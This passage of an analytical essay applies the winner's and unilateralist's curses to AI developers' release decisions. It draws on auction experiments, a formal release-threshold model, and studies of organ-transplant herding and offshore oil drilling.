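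In *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, Louis (2025) used a task much closer to a competitor's restraint. Two players may take a barrel of ten apples. The barrel is equally likely to be good, with no bad apples, or bad, with a number of bad apples that the players know. Each player privately draws one apple, looks at it and puts it back. The second player can get the barrel only if the first rejects it. A computer plays first, and participants know that it rejects the barrel only after drawing a bad apple.

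A bad apple proves that the barrel is bad. The second player gets the barrel only if the first player rejects it, which happens only after the first player draws a bad apple. The second player should therefore always reject the barrel, even after drawing a good apple. Louis had 97 students in Zurich play 40 rounds as the second player, with a computer as the first. Students who drew a good apple correctly rejected the barrel 31% of the time when they had to decide without knowing the computer's choice, and 60% of the time when they first saw the computer reject it.

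In some rounds students could pay 10 points, out of a possible prize of 100, to see the computer's choice before deciding. A fully cursed player would not pay, because they would see no information in the choice. About a third of the students did better when they could see the computer's choice, and they tended to pay for it. They seem to have understood that a rejection was informative without realising that they could get the barrel only if the computer had rejected it. The remaining students divided about equally between those who ignored the computer's choice even when they saw it and those who got both versions right. Louis also fitted formal models of reasoning to the same data, and these classified a majority of students as cursed, so the exact shares are uncertain.

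In experiments on learning from evidence, Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) similarly found that people treat a hypothetical signal as less informative than they should.

AI developers should therefore find it easier to learn from a competitor's restraint when they can observe it than when they have to imagine it. Asking a laboratory's managers to consider that a competitor might hold back may not be enough, since hints did little for Esponda and Vespa's participants. Staff would probably help more by writing out the conclusion, for example that the chance of harm is 47% rather than 25% if the competitor holds back.

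Even after seeing the choice, though, people often made mistakes. In 40% of the rounds in which Louis's students drew a good apple and then saw the computer reject the barrel, they took the barrel even though they had conclusive evidence that it was bad. A real competitor's restraint is weaker evidence, so it is easier to dismiss.

### When the uncertainty is about a probability

In most laboratory auctions, bidders don't know how much the object is worth. *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle* (Ngangoué and Schotter, 2022) compared such auctions with ones in which bidders know the size of the prize but not the chance of getting it. Students at New York University bid for lotteries in groups of four. One lottery had a 60% chance of paying an unknown sum between 30 and 90 credits. The other paid 60 credits with an unknown probability between 30% and 90%. Each bidder received a private signal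 close to the unknown number. A signal of 50 made either lottery worth about 30 credits on average, before any correction for what winning the auction would reveal, so a rational person would bid the same for both.

When the sum was unknown, the students' median bid was 13.6 credits above this uncorrected value. When the probability was unknown, it was 3.8 credits below, close to the rational bid. Winners lost an average of 24 credits when the sum was unknown and still lost 10 when the probability was.

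Further experiments by Ngangoué and Schotter count against the idea that people understand the winner's curse better when they think about probabilities. They asked students who had already taken part in auctions to estimate what a lottery was worth, and then what it was worth if their own signal was the highest of the four. The second estimate should have been lower, but in both kinds of auction the two sets of estimates were almost identical. The students who faced unknown probabilities bid less because they started with more accurate estimates. Those who faced unknown sums overestimated the prize, mainly after competing for it. Students who priced the same lotteries on their own valued both kinds at close to their true worth.

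The chance that a release will cause serious harm is a probability, so AI developers may estimate it less wishfully than they estimate a model's commercial value. But the experiment gives no reason to expect them to draw better conclusions from a competitor's restraint. A developer might also judge the chance of harm well and still release too readily because it overestimates the benefits. For most releases, the size of the harm is uncertain as well as its probability.

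The order of the questions may also matter. When Ngangoué and Schotter asked for the estimates before the students had bid against anyone, the students did lower them on the assumption that they had the highest signal, by about 1 credit when the correct average was 1.7. A developer might likewise do better to estimate the danger, and what a competitor's restraint would imply about it, before discussing the race for customers.

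### Matching a rival's caution in simulated AI races

Two recent experiments put participants in a simplified AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played in pairs as competing companies. In each round they chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but the more often that player had chosen Unsafe, the greater the chance of losing everything.

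Players were more cautious after their rival had been cautious. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one. The researchers looked for this pattern after their planned comparisons had shown no effect, so it needs confirmation.

Even if the pattern is real, these players were not inferring anything about danger, because everyone knew the risks and no rival had private evidence about them. A player might match a rival's Safe choice to return a favour, or because playing Safe was then less likely to leave them behind.

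Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. They fitted a statistical model to predict each player's choices and measured how much the predictions relied on each piece of information. For people, the rival's previous choice accounted for 48% of that reliance. It was also the largest factor for Claude Sonnet 5, at 51%. But GPT-5-nano responded mainly to how far ahead or behind it was, and two Gemini models responded mainly to the level of risk, so there was no common response to a rival's caution.

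Some of these choices may reflect confusion about the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

### From students to company boards

The experiments are better evidence of what kind of mistake a company board is likely to make than of how large that mistake would be. The most direct reason to take the student results seriously is that the construction executives made the same kind of mistake in an unfamiliar auction, despite years of professional bidding. A board deciding whether to release a new kind of model also faces an unfamiliar decision, and it has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than the oil companies had.

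But a board, unlike a student, can take weeks, hire specialists and ask one person to check another's reasoning. Atlantic Richfield needed only a few engineers who understood the problem and managers who would listen to them. Bazerman and Samuelson expected teams to overbid less than individuals, though they did not test this. The stakes for a board are also far higher than the $25 or so that participants earned in Esponda and Vespa's basic voting experiment. That gives the board more reason to think carefully, but also more reason to want a favourable answer.

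The students knew what rule the computer followed, so they could be certain what its choice meant. A board has a harder problem in this respect, because it has to guess why a competitor held back.

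## A model of several well-meaning developers who can each release

The bidders in those experiments were trying to make money for themselves, whereas the unilateralist's curse affects groups whose members want only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the introduction of European rabbits to Australia as an example. In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought them there. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two sent from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

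This only took one person who thought importing rabbits was a good idea, and Austin didn't have to be selfish or unusually foolish to think so. It's less clear whether he should have learned anything from everyone else's inaction, since most of them had probably never considered importing rabbits.

### The chance of a mistaken release

In the paper's model, N developers could each release the same thing. The release has a true value V, which is the same whoever does it and is positive if the release would do more good than harm. Nobody knows V. Each developer has an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall between −1 and +1. Each developer releases if its estimate is above zero, and a single release determines the outcome for everyone.

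Suppose V is −1, so that release would be harmful. A developer gets this wrong only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The release stays off the market only if every developer avoids the mistake, so

chance of a mistaken release = 1 − F(−V)^N

where F(x) is the chance that an error is below x. Here F(1) is 0.84. With one developer the chance of a mistaken release is 16%, with four it is 50% and with five it is 58%. It approaches 100% as the number grows.

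The developers' individual estimates are right on average, but the group errs toward releasing because, as in an auction, the highest estimate decides the outcome. The group rarely misses a good release, because all four developers would have to be too pessimistic. If V is +1, that happens less than one time in a thousand.

The number of AI developers who can each release a risky model depends on the capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a test of practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on this test. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. At least three developers could therefore have published the weights of a model with roughly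 this level of skill.

### Setting a higher release threshold

Developers can reduce the problem without talking to each other by demanding more favourable evidence. Suppose they all adopt the same release threshold T, and consider a developer whose estimate is exactly T. Its choice matters only in the decisive case, where all the other estimates are below T. If release would be worthwhile on average in that case, the threshold is too high. If it would be harmful on average, the threshold is too low. The best threshold is therefore the one at which

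E[V | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T] = 0

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. This is the same reasoning that leads a rational bidder to bid less than its estimate.

To solve the equation, we also need to know how common good and bad releases are. Bostrom and his co-authors assume that, before any tests, V has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors vary as much as the true values do, so a developer with no other information should halve its estimate. For example, an estimate of +1 means an expected value of +0.5.

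The best threshold is 0 with one developer, 0.54 with two, and about 1 with four. In the two-developer case, an estimate of 0.54 would on its own mean an expected value of +0.27, but learning that the other developer's estimate was lower reduces this to zero. The table compares the results of releasing on any positive estimate with those of using these thresholds.

| Developers | Best threshold | Harmful release (V = −1) goes ahead: any positive estimate | Same, with best threshold | Good release (V = +1) goes ahead: any positive estimate | Same, with best threshold |
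|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 97% | 90% |
| 4 | about 1 | 50% | 9% | 99.9% | 94% |

Because of the higher threshold, the four developers now miss 6% of these good releases. But they do better than a single developer on both counts. Having several developers is an advantage if each allows for the others, because a really good release has four chances to be judged worth releasing.

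The thresholds assume that every developer knows how many others there are and that they all use the same rule. If a developer's three competitors would instead release on any positive estimate, it should set its own threshold above 1. When none of them has released, all three must have had unfavourable evidence, which is worse news than three estimates below 1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines a harder version, in which each researcher's evidence about a risky paper is either favourable or unfavourable. Suppose that everyone publishes on favourable evidence. A researcher with favourable evidence should then realise that their choice matters only if no one else publishes, which would mean that all the others had unfavourable evidence, so they should stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, they all stay silent whatever their evidence. The researcher can then infer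 nothing from the others' silence and should go back to following their own evidence, which starts the same reasoning again.

Rational researchers get out of this loop by publishing only some of the time. Suppose there are 15 of them, their evidence is right 75% of the time, and good and harmful papers are equally common and equally important. A researcher with favourable evidence should then publish with a probability of about 15%. The formulas in the post give a 43% chance that the group publishes a harmful paper, much better than the 99% chance if everyone follows their own evidence, and an 18% chance that it fails to publish a good one. A majority vote would reach the wrong decision less than 2% of the time, so when the evidence is this coarse, even perfectly rational researchers lose a lot by not talking to each other.

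### How a release differs from an auction

Holding back does not protect a laboratory if another goes ahead, because a release affects everyone. This differs from an auction, where only the winner bears the loss from overpaying and an oil company that bids cautiously at least keeps its money.

The model also limits each developer to releasing or refraining, so when one refrains, an outsider can't tell whether it found the release slightly harmful or disastrous. By contrast, a company that thinks a drilling lease is probably overvalued can still make a low bid, and others can infer from the bid roughly what it thinks the lease is worth.

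Real developers have more options than releasing a model to everyone or withholding it. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a laboratory that can release to defenders first and must decide how long a head start to give them. A longer head start protects defenders better but increases the laboratory's losses from delaying wider release. Withholding the model completely can also hurt defenders. In the illustrative baseline of *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, for example by stealing it or using a foreign one, while ordinary defenders take about 1.43 years. These figures are assumptions, but they illustrate how a laboratory could get the sign of V wrong by considering only the attackers it would delay.

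The main difference from oil companies is that the developers in the model want the same thing. They would gladly share their evidence and don't need a profit margin. With no competition to counteract caution, the threshold for release should always rise with the number of developers.

The model also applies in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something that needs everyone's agreement. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If a shared safety standard needed every laboratory's signature, the only laboratory to refuse should suspect it had judged the standard too harshly.

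### A private gain from being first

Developers who want the same thing have no reason to depart from the best shared threshold. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical agents who cannot communicate all follow the best shared strategy, none can improve the outcome by switching on its own, which makes the strategy a Nash equilibrium. The proof depends on all the agents placing the same value on each outcome, so it does not apply if a developer gains something for itself by being first.

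When the four developers use a threshold of 1, a developer whose estimate is exactly 1 expects release to be worth zero in the decisive case, so even a tiny private gain would make it release. Suppose a developer that releases alone also gets a private gain of 0.34, about a third of the standard deviation of V, which disappears if others release too. Each developer cares about the common good as much as before, but will now release even if it expects V to be as low as −0.34 in the decisive case. The threshold at which no developer wants to change its behaviour falls to about 0.5, and the chance of a mistaken release at V = −1 rises from 9% to 24%. With a private gain of 0.69, the threshold falls to zero and the chance returns to 50%, even though every developer still allows correctly for the curse.

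If a developer also loses customers when a rival releases first, it is under more pressure to release. It can no longer consider only the decisive case, because it now has a reason to release even when another developer is going to.

A commercial laboratory may also care less about the harm than the model assumes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* assumes that a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of the harm that it bears or takes into account. If that share is 10%, a release that does $500 million of damage is worthwhile to the laboratory when the profit from it exceeds $50 million.

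Competition also makes companies investigate less carefully. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two companies that can each study a project before committing to it or giving up. Whoever commits first earns more, and neither can see what the other is doing. If both start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which neither studies the project and each immediately commits or gives up at random. This equilibrium exists even if studying is free, because a company's rival may commit first while it studies.

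The result changes when companies can see a rival commit but may not see one give up. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2022) finds that a company then correctly infers from a rival's silence that the rival may have had bad news and quietly left, so it looks for more evidence and commits later. This model is closer to the position of AI developers than Bai's is, because a release is usually public and a decision against one often isn't.

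Bobtcheff and her co-authors suggest dealing with winner-takes-all competition first, and regulating the disclosure of bad news only once competition is mild enough. A later version, *Information disclosure in preemption races*, shows that when similar firms compete for a single prize, the race eliminates all the gains, and how much the firms disclose makes no difference to overall welfare. Publishing test results could still protect the public from a dangerous AI model, because the danger is harm to outsiders rather than a poor investment. But disclosure may help less than hoped while most of the reward goes to whoever is first.

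People with no money at stake can also worry about being second. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere could discover this too, and he at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. By Rotblat's reasoning, other scientists' silence was not reassuring, since the people he feared would have kept quiet too. He told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat.

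### How much to discount restraint

The threshold applies to developers who don't know what the others have done. Often a developer can see that competitors have held back and update on that directly. Suppose its own estimate is +1, so it expects a value of +0.5. Four competitors have tested the same model, and each would have released it on any positive estimate. None has released it, so all four must have had negative estimates.

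For each possible value of V, the chance that one competitor has a negative estimate is F(−V), and the chance that all four do is F(−V)^4. The chance for all four is 50% if V is −1 and less than 0.1% if V is +1. When the developer weights each possible V by this chance and by its own evidence, the expected value falls to about −0.54, so it should clearly hold back. A single competitor's refusal would have lowered the expected value to +0.06, which is almost enough to make the developer hold back.

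This calculation assumes that only danger could have stopped the competitors. Suppose instead that each had a 50% chance of refraining for some unrelated reason. The same four refusals are then roughly as much evidence of danger as one refusal that only danger could explain. The expected value of release is about +0.05, so release is just worthwhile.

Shared errors, such as those from a flawed test that everyone uses, are another reason to discount. If half of the variance in each developer's error comes from a shared source, the expected value falls to about −0.25. The developer can't just dismiss the others as mistaken, because its own evidence may have the same flaw.

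The competitors may also have different values, or be more cautious by policy. A competitor that puts more weight on rare disasters, or that has raised its threshold after reading about the unilateralist's curse, will hold back even when the evidence would reassure others. If all four would have released only if their estimate was above +1, their restraint lowers the expected value to about −0.09.

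| What the developer knows about its four competitors | Expected value of release |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.50 |
| Each would have released on any positive estimate | −0.54 |
| The same, but half the variance in everyone's errors is shared | −0.25 |
| Each would have released only on an estimate above +1 | −0.09 |
| Each had a 50% chance of refraining for unrelated reasons | +0.05 |

Any of these discounts is large enough to matter, and a real developer may need to apply several at once. The numbers also depend on how strong the developer's own evidence is, and the developer here started with an estimate of +1, which only mildly favours release.

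If a company would profit greatly from a release but holds back, it has probably seen something worrying. Its restraint is better evidence of danger than that of a company with little to gain, provided the first company was really able to release.

A company can also learn from a competitor dropping out. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, study two companies racing for an invention. Each has some private evidence about whether the research is promising and can see whether the other is still in the race. While both stay in, each takes the other's persistence as a sign that the project is good. When one quits, the other can work out how weak the quitter's evidence was and suddenly becomes less confident. It may then quit at once and regret not having left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the "survivor's curse".

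Their companies worry about wasting money on research that leads nowhere, not about harming anyone. But two laboratories preparing similar releases could reassure each other in the same way, each taking the other's preparations as a sign that release is safe. If one then cancels, the other loses that reassurance and also receives a warning. It should re-examine its own evidence, not just slightly lower its previous estimate of how safe release is.

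### Three remedies

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity". When several people are trying to serve the common good and any one of them could act alone, each should become less likely to act, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The most obvious remedy is for developers to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. If five developers averaged their estimates and released only when the average was positive, the chance of a mistaken release at V = −1 would fall from 58% to about 1%. Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel, so it helps less if the developers share a mistake. If half the variance in their errors is shared, averaging lowers the chance only to about 10%.

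But developers may not know who else has a similar model, and explaining why a finding is dangerous may require revealing it. People also continue to disagree after long discussions of the same facts.

Developers who can't talk can still adjust their beliefs, as in the threshold calculation. In theory, honest disagreement should be rare anyway. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge among them. But real people start from different beliefs, and Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that many could do the calculation. They also point out that the value of a real decision is seldom a single number. The experiments with coin jars and barrels of apples support their doubts about individuals, although large oil companies learned to make a similar correction over many auctions.

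In the remaining approach, which the paper describes as "comply in action, defy in thought", a developer keeps its own opinion but lets the group decide. Almost any rule for doing this will help if everyone follows it. In the paper's deliberately silly example, only the tallest person able to act may do so. With five people, this rule cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 58% to 16%, the same as for one person, but it ignores what the others know.

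A majority vote uses that knowledge. With five developers and V at −1, most of them favour release only 3% of the time. If they can't hold a vote, each can follow a rule of releasing only if it thinks most of the others would approve. This is less reliable, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it should still stop a developer that knows it is unusually optimistic.

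Existing laws and customs can have the same effect. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium lasted until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. National laws help less with risks that cross borders. If one country bans its laboratories from publishing dangerous model weights, the government most in favour of publication is still likely to allow it.

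Any vote also requires deciding who should take part. Limiting it to developers able to release leaves out the public, who will bear most of the consequences. It also leaves out developers that abandoned the capability as too dangerous, which tilts the vote towards release. But it may be unfair to count the vote of a developer that intends to release whatever the result.

Deferring to the majority in action has an advantage over adopting its opinion, because developers who keep forming and stating their own views let the others learn from them. One commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay that criticises the principle, summed up this approach as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." When developers copy the majority's beliefs, their own evidence stays hidden and the apparent agreement means less.

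### Mavericks, whistleblowers and existing safeguards

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues that people acting alone have done far more good than harm. He points to advances that began with individuals who defied the views of their time, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. He thinks that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, and that a general principle of conformity would hold them back further.

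Bostrom and his co-authors concede much of this. In their 2013 working paper, they admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, an example they later cut. They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. The benefits of science and innovation may also have come from one big gamble that happened to pay off, in which case the many successes count as little more than one. Or the curse may have helped by offsetting excessive deference to authority, in which case removing only the curse would have made things worse.

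Only the last of these replies gives a reason to ignore the principle today, and it applies only if people are still too reluctant to act. People in some professions may be. But AI developers are rewarded for releasing first, so there is less reason to think that the curse is correcting for too much caution among them. Many of the historical successes also carried little risk for the public. A hospital could try handwashing on one ward and stop if it didn't work, whereas a developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.

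Hornbein accepts that technologies such as weapons call for caution, but says that their dangers are well known and that people acting from good motives are a minor part of the problem. He would prefer arguments about specific harms. He is right that the curse can't show that a particular release is harmful. Developers can use it only to decide how far to trust their own estimates, and they need some evidence about the specific harm to make those estimates.

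Whistleblowers are a more awkward case. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Outsiders can't judge documents they haven't seen, but an insider could try to imagine what they would say if they had.

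A simpler answer is that Ellsberg had reason to discount his colleagues' restraint. Many of them had careers to protect, and some had taken part in the policies that the Pentagon Papers exposed. They would probably have kept quiet whether or not publication was in the public interest, so Ellsberg could learn little from their silence. Similarly, when an employee is deciding whether to reveal that an AI company is hiding a danger, the silence of colleagues who would lose their jobs for speaking out is weak evidence that doing so would be wrong.

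The 2013 paper also warns that the principle could help powerful groups cooperate against everyone else. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one boss could break up by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves whenever he feels like it. AI companies that agreed to defer to one another could likewise hold back products for their own benefit, and a vote restricted to the companies would not prevent this.

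Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters in most situations, because society already has ways of catching overoptimistic people. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing, even if other chemists would not, because later trials exist to find such problems. Similarly, it is good that people start businesses, even though most fail.

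Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he wrote that future AI would be all three. He also worries about large technology companies because they can release a product to a huge number of people before any regulator reacts. His drug example suggests testing whether anything after the decision to release an AI model would catch a mistake. A company that hosts its own model can still withdraw it, but a developer about to publish weights has no later check, so its last safeguard is its own estimate, corrected for what its competitors seem to know.

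## Refused kidneys, undrilled tracts and abandoned drugs

Transplant patients, oil companies and drug developers regularly have to decide whether to go ahead with something that others have declined or abandoned. Economists have measured how they respond, using records of real, high-stakes decisions. Patients and drug companies treat others' refusals as evidence against a kidney or drug, sometimes too readily. Oil companies, by contrast, often hold back because they hope a neighbour will drill first.

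### Kidneys that other patients refused

In the United States, a points system ranks the patients who could receive a dead donor's kidney, mainly by how long they have waited. Patients decide with their doctors whether to accept the kidney, and it goes to the first who does. Anyone who receives an offer therefore knows that everyone ahead of them refused, but they can't find out why because the reasons are confidential.

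*The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2009) studied 9,384 of these decisions by 338 patients in Texas. Patients accepted only 2.9% of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person in the queue. Patients eventually accepted all 275 kidneys in the sample. Nationally, though, more than 10% of kidneys from dead donors went to waste after repeated refusals, while tens of thousands of people were waiting for one.

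The sample included 58 pairs of kidneys from the same donor, with the same medical measurements and almost the same queue of patients. Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney was accepted sooner. On average, the first went to the 30th patient and the second to the 45th. Luck alone would produce a gap between groups sorted this way, so a statistical analysis of all the offers is better evidence that early refusals can hold a good kidney back. After allowing for the recorded features of the patient and the kidney, each earlier refusal cut the odds of acceptance by about 1.4%, so 30 refusals cut them by about a third.

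Zhang also tested whether the doctors had all seen a defect that was missing from the data and refused without learning from each other. This explanation fitted the decisions less well than a model in which each patient has some private evidence and also learns from earlier refusals, although the comparison depends on assumptions about how the private evidence varies.

In Zhang's model, some refusals are much stronger evidence of a bad kidney than others. About 11% of patients at the head of the queue had a perfect tissue match with the donor, compared with 0.35% of patients overall. Someone who turns down a perfectly matched kidney probably has a strong reason to doubt its quality. Patients in the next dozen or so places almost always refused, but their refusals were weak evidence because they would still be near the front when the next kidney arrived and could be choosy. Patients further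 back had less hope of a better offer, so their refusals meant more. Near the end of the queue, refusals became less informative again, since patients were refusing partly because others had.

### Why ten refusals may contain the evidence of two

An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which later people copy earlier choices, so their own evidence stays hidden. Cascades can form even when everyone is rational. Two 1992 papers described the idea, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

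Suppose 60% of the kidneys on offer are good. Hospitals consider each kidney in turn, and each hospital's private assessment is right 70% of the time. A hospital accepts a kidney if it is more likely to be good than bad. If the first hospital's assessment is unfavourable, the chance that the kidney is good falls from 60% to 39%, so the hospital refuses it.

The second hospital can work this out. A favourable assessment of its own would cancel the first hospital's unfavourable one and bring the chance back to 60%, so the second hospital would accept the kidney. If it refuses, its assessment must also have been unfavourable, and the chance falls to 22%.

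For the third hospital, even a favourable assessment would raise the chance that the kidney is good only from 22% to 39%, so it refuses whatever its assessment. The fourth hospital therefore learns nothing from the third's refusal and faces the same choice. After ten refusals the chance is still 22%, because only the first two provided any evidence. Ten independent unfavourable assessments would have lowered it to about 0.03%.

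In this example, the first two assessments are unfavourable for 9% of good kidneys, and every later hospital then refuses them. But the cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. If the eleventh hospital's assessments were right 90% of the time, a favourable one would raise the chance that the kidney is good to 71%, and the hospital would accept it.

A laboratory that sees ten competitors holding back a similar model should therefore ask how many of them decided before they knew about the others. Releases can also cascade, because later laboratories can see releases as well as refusals. In the kidney queue, only refusals accumulate, because the first acceptance ends the queue.

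### How often hospitals ignore their own judgement

De Mel, Munshi and colleagues (2020), in *Herding in Quality Assessment*, looked for cascades among UK transplant centres, using data on every liver and kidney from a dead donor that the health service offered them between 2006 and 2015. Each centre had 45 minutes to decide on an offer. Centres or the health service discarded 40% of the livers and 22% of the kidneys.

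A centre that refuses an organ after another has refused it may be judging the organ independently. The first centre accepts many of the good organs, so those it refuses are worse on average, and the second would refuse more of them even if it ignored the first centre's decisions. This effect is stronger when the first centre judges organs well.

To get around the problem, the researchers ran two tests that compared centres of different ability, and found copying in both. If every centre relied on its own assessment, a second centre with good judgement should respond more to the worse supply of organs than one with poor judgement. Copying can reverse this pattern, because a centre with poor judgement has more reason to defer completely to a skilled one. The other test looked at centres in third place. A second centre that refuses automatically does not filter out any good organs, so if copying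 is common, the second centre's ability should affect the third centre's decisions less than the first centre's ability does.

De Mel and colleagues used a fuller model to estimate that centres ignored their own assessments in 42% of liver decisions and 32% of kidney decisions. Yet discards were only about 10% higher than if centres had shared all their assessments. If centres had ignored earlier refusals, discards would have been 35% lower than under full sharing, but only because centres would have accepted many bad organs.

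Skilled centres limited the damage because they were often willing to accept an organ that others had refused. The queues were also short, rarely more than eight centres, so a cascade had little time to grow. A later version of the paper, *Herding with Heterogeneous Ability* (2021), warns that the losses might well be substantial in the United States. AI is closer to the British case in one respect, since only a few laboratories can build the most advanced models. It is less clear whether any of them is skilled and confident enough to go against a mistaken consensus.

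### Refusals with and without reasons

Zhang used the estimated model to simulate what would happen if patients had more or less information. The table shows how often their decisions would differ from the ones they would make if they knew each kidney's true quality.

| What patients take into account | Wrong refusals (% of decisions) | Wrong acceptances (% of decisions) | Total expected benefit to patients (model units) |
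|---|---|---|---|
| Own assessment only | 3.9 | 7.9 | 64.9 |
| Own assessment and earlier refusals | 10.1 | 0.8 | 88.6 |
| Own assessment and all earlier assessments | 1.3 | 1.4 | 102.2 |

Patients who learn from earlier refusals reject more good kidneys, but they still do much better than if they ignored the refusals, because they avoid most of the bad kidneys. They do best when they also know what the earlier patients' doctors thought of the kidney. A patient might have refused a kidney despite a favourable assessment, for example because the tissue match was poor. If the next patient knows this, the refusal can be evidence that the kidney is good.

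A more recent study suggests that a brief explanation may not be enough. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (Doval, Echenique and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,786 offers of lungs from 548 donors, made by a large American organ agency in 2019 and 2020. Patients and their doctors first had an hour to give a provisional answer. Those who said yes then made a final decision, knowing their place in the queue and the recorded reasons for any earlier refusals. Patients and doctors provisionally accepted over 95% of offers but finally accepted fewer than 1%, and nobody received the lungs of 258 of the donors.

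Each place further back in the queue lowered the odds of final acceptance by about 5%, after adjusting for the recorded features of the donor and patient, but had no significant effect on the provisional answer. This is what one would expect if patients became more doubtful on learning that others had refused. The evidence is not conclusive, because provisional answers depend mostly on practical matters such as whether a surgical team is free, and lungs with unrecorded defects would also travel further down the queue. But if the effect is real, patients treated refusals as bad news even when they had been told the reasons.

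Doval and colleagues also simulated hiding patients' places in the queue. In the simulation, more lungs were transplanted, but recipients benefited less on average. AI developers would make a similar mistake if they ignored competitors' restraint to avoid copying it.

### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

Oil companies also have to decide whether and when to drill after they win a lease. In the Gulf of Mexico, they generally had five years to start drilling or lose the lease. A well is expensive, and neighbouring tracts often share the same geology, so a company can learn a lot about its own tract by letting a neighbour drill first.

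Suppose two companies hold neighbouring tracts, and there is a 50% chance that both contain oil and a 50% chance that neither does. A well costs $10 million, and a tract with oil is worth $30 million before the cost of the well. A company that drills now makes an average profit of $5 million (half of $30 million, minus $10 million). If it instead waits for its neighbour to drill, and drills only if the neighbour finds oil, it makes $20 million half the time and loses nothing otherwise, an average of $10 million. Even if a year's delay reduces this to $9 million, going second is more profitable.

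The trouble is that the neighbour can reason in the same way. Suppose this is the second-last year of both leases, so that a company that waits and learns nothing will drill next year for an average of $4.5 million in today's terms. Let q be the chance that the neighbour drills this year. A company is indifferent between drilling and waiting when

5 = 9q + 4.5(1 − q)

which gives q = 1/9. If both companies follow this rule, there is a 79% chance that neither drills this year, even though both think their tracts are worth drilling. An outsider who took their inaction as a bad opinion of the geology would be wrong. Economists call this kind of contest, in which each side hopes the other will give in first, a "war of attrition".

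Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, tested this idea on Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1980. For each year of the lease, they examined what affected whether companies started drilling, and the results of that drilling. Companies could in principle have agreed on who would drill and shared the cost, but Hendricks and Porter concluded that models in which companies act separately described the timing better than models in which they cooperate. Lin (2019) explains that companies explore too little early in the lease because they wait for their neighbours to drill.

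*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) uses records of offshore exploration to estimate how companies trade off drilling now against learning from others. It estimates that the industry's total gains would be 52% higher if companies had no incentive to wait for their neighbours' results, and 24% higher if information flowed perfectly between them. Hodgson notes that companies have less reason to explore when competitors can use their results for free, but that keeping results private can lead companies to repeat each other's work.

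Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, showed in theory that companies tend to drill too much, rather than too little, if they believe an area probably contains a large pool of oil. Bargaining over who should drill can correct underdrilling but not overdrilling, because companies have a reason to hide what they know.

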